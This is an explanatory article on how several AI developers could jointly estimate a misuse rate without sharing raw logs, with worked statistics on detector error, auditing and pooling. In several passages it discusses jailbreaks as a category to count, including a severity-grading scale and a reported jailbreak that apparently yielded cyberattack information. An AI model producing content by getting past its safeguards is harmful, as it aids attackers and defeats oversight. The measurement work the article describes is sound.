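# Estimating AI misuse rates across developers without sharing raw logs

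## What a shared misuse rate is, and who holds the data

A misuse rate is the share of an AI system's use that breaks a stated rule, such as a ban on help with fraud or malware. The companies that develop and run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate this rate from their raw logs, which are the records of individual prompts, replies and accounts on their servers. Each developer can see only its own users' logs, and a ministry or standards body that wants a rate for the whole market has access to none. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes data on real-world use as "concentrated in a handful of labs". Privacy and competition discourage developers from sharing logs, since a rival can learn from usage data who a company's customers are.

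A shared misuse rate would be one figure for several developers together. Suppose there are K developers, and developer j holds n_j records, of which y_j are events, meaning records that count as misuse. With N records in all, the pooled estimate is

p = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_K) / N

The shared misuse rate is the rate an analyst would compute from all the developers' raw logs combined. The practical problem is how closely the developers can estimate it while each keeps its own logs.

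### Unit, rule, period and denominator

Two developers can combine their misuse rates only if they agree on the unit they are counting. The unit may be a message, a conversation, an account or a request sent through a programming interface (API), and the choice affects the rate. Cyber Daily quoted an example from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). About 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators. The rate per user was three times higher, even though the message rate also included implicit indicators, because one message among hundreds is enough for a user to be counted. These figures concern distress, not misuse, but the choice of unit affects misuse rates in the same way.

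The rule matters at least as much. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) uses "jailbreak" to mean an attack in which a user deliberately coerces a model into producing restricted content, with prompts built to get past its refusals. Such a prompt is an attempted jailbreak whether or not the model complies, and a successful one if the model produces the content. Misuse can also happen without a jailbreak, as when a user asks plainly and the model complies, or when a user pastes harmful material into an ordinary task such as translation. The same paper treats the second case as a separate risk.

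These categories give very different numbers. In an invented example, 10,000 conversations include 50 attempts and 5 successes. The attempt rate is then 0.5%, the rate of successful jailbreaks is 0.05%, and the success rate per attempt is 10%. A developer with strong safeguards can have many attempts and few successes, so a ministry that wants to know how users behave needs the attempt rate, and one that wants to know how well safeguards work needs the success rate per attempt. Knostic, a security vendor, reviewed chats that people had shared online and found sensitive material in 0.94% of them, more than a hundred times the rate of successful jailbreaks, which was about 0.007% (one chat).

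The period also has to be the same for every developer, because misuse changes quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax to train its own models on Claude's outputs. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Misuse rates for the weeks before and after such a release may reflect quite different conduct.

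Finally, the denominator is the full set of units from which the events come, so it has to cover the same products as the numerator. If a developer counts events on its consumer chatbot, its API and its business accounts, but divides by consumer conversations alone, the result is not a valid share because the denominator leaves out the API and business use.

### What developers publish

Most public figures on misuse are counts of enforcement actions. Anthropic, for example, publishes how many accounts it bans in each half-year. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the January and July editions of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

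| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The last total is almost eight times the one before it, but misuse of Claude may not have risen by the same factor. Anthropic doesn't give the number of active accounts alongside these totals, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise reflects a larger user base. The stated rules also changed. For the first two periods, Anthropic referred only to breaches of its Usage Policy. From the January 2026 edition onwards, it also named its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which concerns where people may use its products. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country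 breaks that policy even if they do nothing harmful with the model. It is unclear whether enforcement changed or only the description of it, so the earlier and later totals may not count the same thing.

Detection also changed, for example in child-safety reporting. Anthropic's figures for material reported to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse reports, were 421, 613, 5,005 and 15,079 over the same four half-years. Until mid-2025 the company described a system that matched uploads against known images. It later added classifiers that can recognise new ones. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) attributes only 2,018 reports to these classifiers and 12,614 to matching, so the classifiers explain at most part of the rise. The unit also changed from pieces of content to reports.

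Anthropic overturned about 3% of appealed bans in the second half of 2025 and nearly 11% in the first half of 2026. The increase could mean that its detector is catching more harmless accounts, but it could also come from a change in who appeals or in how Anthropic reviews appeals.

A count of banned accounts also doesn't show how many people misused a model, because one operator can run many accounts. Anthropic describes commercial services that resell access to its models through networks of fraudulent accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000. When Anthropic bans one account, a new one replaces it. A more vigilant developer could therefore ban the same operator thousands of times, and its count of banned accounts would rise because its enforcement had improved.

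OpenAI's counts are also hard to combine with these. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, but no total of banned accounts. Comparing this figure with Anthropic's 15,079 means little without the number of users or uploads on each service. OpenAI warns in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that its moderation data may not be comparable across services or reporting periods. One piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and OpenAI lists warnings to users under suspensions.

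A sample gives something much closer to a rate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the model was distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The study measures "disempowerment" rather than misuse, since the user typically breaks no rule, but a misuse rate requires the same design. The unit was a conversation, the period was one week in December 2025, and the denominator was the sampled consumer conversations. The researchers' rule for classifying conversations was a scale from "none" to "severe". After a filter removed purely technical conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 applied the scale to each of the rest, and the researchers checked the classifiers against human labels.

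According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70, so the choice of severity threshold changed the rate by a factor of twenty or more. These rates apply only to consumer traffic. To look for a trend between late 2024 and late 2025, the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps conversations for a limited time. The rate rose in this sample, but the researchers could not tell whether behaviour had changed or only the kind of person who leaves ratings.

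OpenAI also publishes regular usage data from samples, though not about misuse. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and leaves out business accounts and Codex, its coding product. In the notes to the first version of the dataset, OpenAI described a sample of 100,000 messages a month from adult accounts, which automated classifiers sorted into seven broad topics such as writing, technical help and seeking information. None of the topics is misuse, so a request for malicious code would presumably be counted as technical help, along with harmless requests.

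Company reports can hide sensitive use by counting it under a larger category, even when every number is correct. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) observes that recent usage reports from model companies don't mention erotic or pornographic content, which other evidence shows to be common, and suggests that the companies may have counted it this way.

### What developers and researchers can already exchange

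Developers have a channel for confidential exchange about misuse. In March 2025, the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* divides this information into vulnerabilities, which include jailbreaks; threats, such as the actors behind an attack; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that firms had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, with legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum also plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership.

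Usage rates are not among the categories. A firm can learn from the exchange that a jailbreak exists, but the agreement does not provide for telling it how often the jailbreak appears on other services. A common collection of jailbreaks would still help with one part of a shared rate, because every developer could write the rule from the same examples.

Outside researchers have been asking for access to developers' chat logs for some time. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the US Center for Democracy and Technology, proposed that developers share the logs through safeguards such as data clean rooms, closed environments where analysts can run queries without taking records away. Anthropic tried a more restricted arrangement in 2026. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Claude answered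 the researchers' questions about each conversation on Anthropic's servers, and the researchers received categories and the share of conversations in each, without seeing any conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) states that the sample excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and that the company could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules. Anthropic left most categories describing misuse in place. The ones it removed or edited described how users got around its safeguards, and they covered 4.28% of the reviewed conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR. These categories matter most to anyone who wants a jailbreak rate.

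Those percentages should not be read as jailbreak rates. Anthropic cautions that Claude forms the categories by grouping similar summaries, that it often gives them alarming names, and that a second run on the same data would divide them differently. If a question requires the model to find a problem in every conversation, it will report one. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed classifiers for measuring how common a behaviour is, and open-ended categories for understanding what the behaviour consists of. The same advice applies to a shared rate, so the developers would need one written question with a "nothing notable" answer, rather than themes each had found in its own logs.

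As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a misuse rate computed jointly from several developers' own logs. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the computer scientist Anka Reuel says of the companies' usage reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, gathers 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 users agreed to share, covering 52 models. These conversations allow comparison across developers, but they are a tiny fraction of the traffic.

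The nearest thing to a cross-developer rate comes from chats that users have made public. *sharetrawl* (2026) collected such chats from nine platforms and ran 243,997 of them through the same two models, a cheap one to screen and a stronger one to score. The models flagged 6.15% of the chats, ranging from 2.28% on Perplexity to 10.37% on Grok. More than four-fifths of the flagged chats are labelled "misinformation" and only 1,173, or 0.48% of all chats scored, are labelled "jailbreak", so the overall rate mainly measures something other than jailbreaks. It also depends heavily on Grok, which supplies a third of the chats and more than half of the flags. *sharetrawl* cautions that its mix of platforms reflects which chats it could find, and that people share what is interesting, funny or outrageous.

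Other public collections have their own distortions. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) studied the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million chats. The collection's makers had applied one classifier throughout, so differences between the 25 models do not come from different detectors. But the users were there to test and compare models, and adversarial prompts were unusually frequent. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) ran two detectors over public chats from five platforms. One detector found the most toxic replies on Claude, and the other found the most on Grok. Only the developers' own logs contain ordinary use in its actual proportions.

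### The statistics behind a joint estimate

In an invented example, a developer draws 1,000 conversations at random from a month's logs. Reviewers read them and find 20 that break the rule. The estimated misuse rate, meaning the rate calculated from the sample, is 20/1,000, or 2%.

Another draw of 1,000 might contain 17 events, or 24. The variance measures how widely the estimates would scatter over many such draws, as an average squared distance from their mean. The standard error is its square root. For a share p among n independent records it is

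√(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. About 95% of samples yield an estimate within two standard errors of the truth, so the developer would report 2% with a confidence interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. To halve the standard error it would need four times as many conversations.

Sample size matters most when events are rare. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, 1 in 1,300 of 1.5 million conversations is about 1,150 cases, and the formula puts the standard error at only 3% of the rate, if the conversations are independent. *sharetrawl*'s maintainers had a much smaller sample. They checked 2,000 chats that their screening model had rejected and found one that it should have passed on. The estimated miss rate is 0.05%, or about 76 chats in the whole collection, but the interval runs from 0.01% to 0.28%, so there could be as many as 429.

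Bias is an error that pushes every sample's estimate in the same direction. If the developer in the example samples only consumer accounts, and its business customers misuse the model less, the estimate will be too high for the service as a whole. A larger sample reduces the standard error but not the bias, so an estimate from a very large log can be very precise and still wrong. A detector that misses half of all misuse also causes bias that a larger sample does not reduce.

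The developers will often want to know how misuse varies with account type or language, which requires a model. Most models in this field use log-odds. In the example, the odds of misuse are 20 to 980, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, −3.89. A rate must lie between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so a model can add effects together without producing an impossible rate.

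Logistic regression does this. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 conversations came from accounts less than a week old, with 12 events among them, and the other 800 from older accounts, with 8 events. Let x be 1 for a new account and 0 for an old one. The model is

log-odds of misuse = θ_0 + θ_1 x

and the best fit has θ_0 = −4.60, which corresponds to the 1% rate among old accounts, and θ_1 = 1.84. Since exp(1.84) is about 6.3, the odds of misuse are 6.3 times higher for new accounts. Two developers with very different shares of new accounts could compare their rates within each group.

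To find the best fit, a computer minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model matches the data. In logistic regression each record contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With a single parameter θ, the log-odds for all conversations alike, the average loss for y events in n records is

L(θ) = −(1/n) [y ln p + (n − y) ln(1 − p)], where p = exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ))

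The gradient is the slope of this loss. Here it equals p − y/n, the model's rate minus the observed rate. The Hessian is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes, and here it equals p(1 − p).

Suppose the computer starts from a guess of 5%. The gradient is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, which is positive, so a lower θ will fit better. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian, 0.0475, gives a downward step of 0.63 in log-odds, which brings the rate to 2.7%. Two more steps bring it to 2.1% and then 2.0%, where the gradient is almost zero and the search can stop. The Hessian at that point also gives the precision of the result. The more sharply the loss curves, the narrower the range of θ that fits almost as well. The standard error of θ is 1/√(n × Hessian), or 0.23 in the example. With several parameters, the gradient becomes a list of slopes and the Hessian a square table of curvatures, but they are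 used in the same way.

The average loss over all N records is the average of the developers' own losses, each weighted by that developer's share n_j/N of the records. The same holds for gradients and Hessians, so if all developers evaluate their gradients at the same value of θ, they can compute the exact gradient for the pooled logs without sharing any records. In the one-parameter model, a developer that sends n_j and its gradient is in effect sending only n_j and its count y_j. With more parameters, the gradient carries more information about the users whose records produced it.

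## Making local figures measure the same thing

The pooled estimate assumes that y_j, the number of events at developer j, is known. But a developer knows only how many records its own detector flagged under its own rule. If the rules or detectors differ, pooling the raw logs would not help if every record kept its old label, and a method that imitates the pooled estimate from summaries can do no better. The developers therefore need a common rule before they choose how to combine their figures. Each must then find out how far its flagged rate is from its misuse rate under that rule.

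### Which conversations enter the count

A company that studies its logs usually filters them first, and the filter can change a rate severalfold. *The AI Observatory*, a paper by Reuel, Longpre and colleagues under review for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, tests one such filter on the AI Observatory project's collection of consenting users' chats with many models. The filter reproduces the work-focused selection used in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It would exclude 48% of the conversations, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026).

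Harassment or hate also appeared more often in the excluded conversations (27.5%, compared with 5.66% in Anthropic's analysis), as did sexual content (16.7%, compared with 2.4%). If the lower figures describe the conversations that pass the filter, then about 16% of the whole collection contains harassment or hate, roughly three times the rate an analyst would report from the half that passes. The researchers could make this comparison because they had labelled all 85,633 exchanges with the same 145 features, including topic, style of interaction and sensitive use.

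The 48% is a share of the Observatory's collection, and the share of Claude's own traffic could be quite different. The collection combines seven older datasets, including chats shared by Grok users and WildChat, which offered a free public service to people who agreed to be recorded. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also uses WildChat, warns against treating differences between such collections as representative rates. According to MINT Research, Anthropic replied that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions. A study of the economy can reasonably filter out small talk, but in a study of misuse the same filter would remove many of the events it needs to count.

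Other filters remove misuse deliberately. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyses 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, but before sharing the data Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use excluded messages from banned accounts, logged-out users, people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of training. Both choices protect users or researchers, but they would make a misuse rate from either dataset far too low. The size of the error would also differ, because Anthropic removed only the offending conversations while OpenAI removed every message from banned accounts.

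Developers can start from the same list of categories and still measure different things. *Where can AI be used* (2026) compares how Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI sorted conversations by work activity. All three started from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Anthropic used Claude to sort conversations into Anthropic's own three-level grouping of O*NET tasks. Microsoft used GPT-4o and OpenAI used GPT-5 mini to match conversations to a broader set of O*NET activities, and OpenAI then reported its results at an even broader level. An outsider can't tell whether a difference between their figures comes from the users, the level of detail or the model that did the sorting.

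For jailbreaks, the benchmark consortium MLCommons (2026) has published a shared classification of attacks that a user makes in a single prompt. It sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model and assigns each one to exactly one category. If a prompt could fall under both "role play" and "encoding", one developer might count it twice and another once, and their category totals would not be comparable. The classification covers only the method of attack, so developers would still have to agree on how much harm an attack must do before it counts.

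### A scale for severity

A jailbreak can produce anything from a rude joke to working malware, and developers don't grade the results the same way. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers contest the severity of jailbreaks that researchers report, and asks them to share their criteria. The severity of one jailbreak was publicly disputed after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and its exact severity remained in dispute.

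In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale that grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easily an attacker can deploy it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to score software vulnerabilities. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). If all of them adopted the scale, it would cover most of the large American developers, though not xAI, the maker of Grok.

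Anthropic had already published a draft scale with very similar criteria, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July. It shows in detail how such a score can work. Anthropic grades a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on
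- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is assigned level 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

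With a scale like this, developers could write the same threshold into their rule, such as "conversations in which a jailbreak of level 2 or higher succeeded", which would settle one part of the definition. But a technique's level doesn't indicate how many people have used it. Anthropic's draft also covers only cybersecurity, so a shared rate for fraud or weapons would need another scale. And reviewers have some discretion to raise a level, so two developers could still grade the same technique differently.

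Levels can also change over time while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found it then would have given attackers something new, so the jailbreak would have scored high. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak scores zero. To track a rate over several years, developers would therefore have to fix the comparison date or grade old and new conversations against the same set of tools.

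### What detector errors do to a rare rate

Once the rule is fixed, each developer needs a detector to apply it to millions of records. Detectors can give widely different results. Yan and colleagues ran two of them over public chats. Detoxify, an open classifier, marked 4.1% of users' messages and 1.6% of the models' replies as toxic, while OpenAI's moderation tool marked 2.9% of users' messages and 3.2% of replies. The results differed even on whether users or models were toxic more often. Some of the gap may exist because the researchers used Detoxify only on languages it supports.

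A single company's detection threshold can also change between models. Anthropic's classifiers block the requests it wants to stop, plus a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and acknowledges that a wider margin blocks more harmless requests. If it counted blocked requests as misuse, its misuse rate would have risen with the new model even if users' behavior hadn't changed. The classifiers also block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Whether such a request is misuse depends on who is asking and whether they have that permission, which may not be clear from the conversation.

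To correct for these errors, let p be the misuse rate and q the flagged rate. Se is the detector's sensitivity, the share of true misuse that it flags, and Sp is its specificity, the share of harmless use that it leaves alone. Misuse makes up a share p of the records, and the detector flags a share Se of it. Harmless use makes up the remaining 1 − p, and the detector wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of that. The flagged rate is the sum:

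q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives q = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if all use were harmless. The denominator adjusts for the misuse that the detector misses. The formula requires Se + Sp to exceed 1, which holds whenever the detector flags a larger share of misuse than of harmless use.

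In a hypothetical example, developers A and B each hold 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is misuse. Each developer's detector has a sensitivity of 90%, but the detectors' specificities differ by 0.05 percentage points.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| Misuse in the logs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misuse that the detector flags | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless conversations that it flags | 9,999 | about 5,000 |
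| Flagged rate | 0.109% | 0.059% |
| Share of flags that are real misuse | 8% | 15% |

Developer A appears to have almost twice as much misuse as developer B, although both have the same amount. Both flagged rates are also several times the true rate of 0.01%. Counts of banned accounts have the same weakness if a company bans accounts based on these flags.

If each developer puts its own specificity into the formula, both get the correct answer of 1 in 10,000. But the specificity has to be almost exactly right. Suppose developer A's analysts believe its specificity is 99.9%. If the true figure is 0.01 percentage points lower, at 99.89%, the flagged rate is 0.119% and the corrected rate comes out at 2.1 in 10,000, more than double the true rate. If the true figure is 0.01 percentage points higher, at 99.91%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible.

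Errors in sensitivity matter much less here. If the analysts believe sensitivity is 80% when it is really 90%, the corrected rate rises only from 1 to 1.13 in 10,000. This is because an error in sensitivity affects only the records of misuse, while an error in specificity affects all the harmless records, and there are 9,999 of those for every record of misuse. Errors in specificity also matter less as misuse becomes more common. At a true misuse rate of 2%, believing specificity is 99.9% when it is really 99.89% would move the corrected rate only to about 2.01%.

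### Auditing flagged and unflagged records

Few developers could know their specificity to a hundredth of a percentage point. To estimate it with a standard error of that size, reviewers would have to label about 100,000 harmless records, and the resulting uncertainty would still be as large as the misuse rate in the example. A developer can avoid the problem by auditing its own traffic in two parts. Reviewers read a random sample of flagged records and find the share v that is real misuse. They also read a random sample of unflagged records and find the share u that the detector missed. The misuse rate is then

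p = q × v + (1 − q) × u

The developer doesn't need a separate figure for specificity here, because reviewers can count the false alarms by reading the flagged records. Suppose developer A's reviewers read 1,000 of its 10,899 flagged conversations and find 83 cases of misuse. Multiplying that 8.3% by the share of all conversations that were flagged gives 0.9 cases of flagged misuse per 10,000 conversations, with a standard error of about 0.09. A few people could do this review in a week or two.

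Misuse is much harder to measure in the unflagged records. Developer A's detector missed 100 cases among almost 10 million conversations, so only about 1 unflagged conversation in 100,000 is misuse. Reviewers who read 3,000 of them will almost certainly find none. If a share u of records is misuse, the chance of finding none in n records is (1 − u)^n, which is close to exp(−nu). This chance falls to 5% when nu is about 3, so reviewers who find none can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

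If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged records and find no misuse, the upper limit on the misuse rate among unflagged records is 1 in 1,000. After adding the misuse found among flagged records, developer A could say only that its overall rate is between about 1 and 11 in 10,000. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the size of the misuse rate itself, reviewers would have to read 30,000 unflagged records and find no misuse.

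The rule also helps in judging claims that a classifier made no errors. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* describes how the researchers refined their classifier prompts until the classifiers reached 100% accuracy on the sampled data. This is a good sign for common categories such as conversation topic, but it would prove little for rare misuse. Even on a fresh sample of 300 conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of 1%, a hundred times the misuse rate in the example. A perfect score on the sample used to refine the prompts is even weaker evidence, since the prompts may fit that sample especially well.

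The precision of an estimated misuse rate depends mainly on how many misuse events the labeled sample contains, so a developer needs more labels when misuse is rarer. For rare events, the standard error is about 10% of the rate when a random sample contains 100 events, and about 25% when it contains 16. At a misuse rate of 1 in 100, a sample of about 10,000 records contains 100 events. At 1 in 10,000, it takes about a million records to find that many. Labeling a million records at one minute each would take one reviewer more than eight years of full-time work.

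If developer A's reviewers label 1,000 flagged and 100,000 unflagged conversations in the two-part audit, the standard error of the combined estimate is about 14% of the rate. A simple random sample would need more than 500,000 labels to be as precise. If the detector gives each record a score, reviewers can save more effort by reading a larger share of the records just below the threshold and giving each of these a smaller weight in the estimate. This works well when most missed cases score just below the threshold, but poorly for jailbreaks disguised well enough to score the same as ordinary requests, as successful ones often are.

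### Combining machine and human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a general way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. The developer lets a model label all its records and has people label a random sample of the same records. It then takes the rate according to the machine, and adds the difference between the human rate and the machine rate in the sample:

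estimate = machine rate in all records + (human rate − machine rate) in the sample

In an invented example, a model labels a million conversations and marks 1.20% as misuse. Reviewers label a random 10,000 of them and find misuse in 1.00%, while the model had marked 1.18% of the same 10,000. The combined estimate is 1.20% + (1.00% − 1.18%), or 1.02%. If the model and the reviewers disagreed on 38 conversations in the sample, the standard error is 0.06 percentage points. With the human labels alone, it would be 0.10 points, and matching the combined estimate would take about 25,000 labels. The combined estimate is also unbiased, however biased the model is, if the reviewers are right and the sample is random.

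The saving requires the detector to disagree with the reviewers less often than misuse occurs. Developer A's detector is wrong about roughly 10 conversations in 10,000, but only 1 in 10,000 is misuse. The basic version of the method would therefore give an estimate with ten times the variance of one based on the human labels alone, so developer A would do better to ignore its detector.

A later version of the method avoids this by giving machine labels less weight when they are less informative. For rare events, it reduces the number of human labels needed by approximately the detector's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its flags that are real. For Developer A, that is 90% × 8%, or only about 7%. If 90% of its flags were real, the reduction would be 81%. A developer with a rare problem should therefore make its flags more precise before relying on this method, for example by having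 a stronger model check the 10,899 flagged conversations. Even an expensive model would be affordable, because it would read only about one conversation in a thousand.

All these methods rely on the reviewers' labels being correct. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 harmless conversation in 10,000 as misuse, the estimate from a simple random sample in the example will be twice the true rate. Developers can reduce this error with little extra work by having a second person read every conversation the first reviewer marked, since there will be few of them. But if all the reviewers work for the same company and have had the same training, repeated readings won't correct a difference between how they and other developers' reviewers interpret the rule.

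Some developers may not be able to use human reviewers at all. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Microsoft's study of how people use Microsoft 365 Copilot at work, analyzed conversations in an "eyes-off" environment, where nobody could read the raw text and only aggregate figures could leave. A second model could replace the reviewers, but its error rates would also be unknown, and it might well miss the same cases as the detector. Customers could also volunteer conversations for review, though people who misuse a product are unlikely to do so. A joint rate may therefore have to show business products separately, with wider intervals.

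### Whether one test can measure every detector

It would be simpler to send every developer the same set of known harmful and harmless cases and measure each detector on it. Outside organisations already test models this way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of the same jailbreak attacks on 54 models. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

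Both tests fairly compare how models respond to a fixed set of requests. A misuse rate depends on what people ask in practice and how well a detector finds misuse in the logs, and neither test measures these. A developer could run its detector on a similar test set, but the detector's errors there might be very different from its errors on real traffic.

The same detector can have different specificities at two developers. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of legitimate security work and 0.05% of all other harmless use. If security work makes up 1% of developer A's harmless traffic, the detector's specificity there is 99.90%. If it makes up 0.1% of developer B's, the specificity is about 99.95%. These nearly match the values in the earlier table, where the difference made one developer appear to have nearly twice the misuse of the other. A common test set with one fixed share of security work would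 give both developers the same specificity, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

Test sets also tend to overstate sensitivity. Their harmful cases come from jailbreaks that somebody has already noticed, and developers have probably trained their detectors on many of the same examples. Attacks that every detector misses are the least likely to be in the test set. Keeping the test cases secret, as Gray Swan does, prevents developers from training on them, but the set still lacks attacks that nobody has found.

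A common test set is more useful for checking whether reviewers agree. The developers could write several hundred artificial conversations, including many borderline ones, and have each company's reviewers label them under the common rule. If one company's reviewers mark 60 as misuse and another's mark 90, the rule needs clearer wording, and the companies can learn this without sharing any real conversations. They could also share one detector and each run it on their own logs. This would remove the differences between detectors, but each company would still need an audit, because the detector's errors depend on the traffic. The remaining differences in the figures should then mostly reflect real differences between the companies' users.

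Each developer would then report its audited rate with a standard error that includes the uncertainty of the audit. Developer A's flagged rate has a standard error of about 1% of its value, because it is based on more than 10,000 flags. Its misuse rate has a standard error of about 14%, even after reviewers have labelled 101,000 conversations. A joint estimate that used the 1% figure would give developer A's data far too much weight.

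## When adding up local counts is enough

Developers can estimate a plain misuse rate without fitting a joint model. Each developer j sends two numbers, its count of misuse events y_j and its count of records n_j. The total events divided by the total records is exactly the pooled estimate, because adding the separate counts gives the same totals as counting one combined log.

The following invented example uses new figures for developers A and B, adds a small developer C, and assumes that all three have already corrected their counts for detector errors.

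| Developer | Events | Conversations | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 10 million | 0.4 |
| B | 900 | 3 million | 3.0 |
| C | 10 | 50,000 | 2.0 |
| All three | 1,310 | 13.05 million | 1.0 |

If the developers sent only their rates, an analyst might take the plain average, which is 1.8 in 10,000. That is almost twice the pooled rate, because C has 0.4% of the conversations but a third of the weight. Weighting each rate by its precision, as researchers often do when they combine published studies, gives a result that is too low, 0.5 in 10,000, because a low rate has a small standard error and A therefore gets most of the weight. Only weights proportional to n_j give the pooled rate, so every developer has to disclose its denominator.

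The counts are also sufficient statistics, which means that they contain all the information the logs hold about the rate. Suppose every conversation has the same chance p of being misuse, independently of the others. The probability of developer j's exact sequence of events and harmless conversations is p^(y_j) × (1 − p)^(n_j − y_j). Multiplying these across the developers, and writing Y for the total number of events, gives

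p^Y × (1 − p)^(N − Y)

If all developers share the same misuse rate p, an analyst who has the totals Y and N would learn nothing more about p from the raw logs. If each developer has its own rate, the analyst needs each developer's pair of counts, but still not the raw logs. The body that adds up the counts should therefore keep the pairs, also because a pooled rate may not describe any developer's users well.

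### The confidence interval

When events are rare, the standard error of the pooled rate is close to √Y/N. Here that is √1,310 divided by 13.05 million, or 0.028 per 10,000, and the 95% interval runs from 0.95 to 1.06. In practice the interval will usually be wider, for two reasons.

The counts come from audits, so they have errors of their own. If each developer's count has a standard error of 14%, as in the two-part audit described earlier, the errors are 56 events for A, 126 for B and 1.4 for C. If these errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 138 events, and the interval becomes roughly 0.8 to 1.2. Most of this uncertainty comes from B, so extra reviewing would help most there. However, if reviewers at all three companies read the rule too broadly, their errors would add up instead of partly cancelling.

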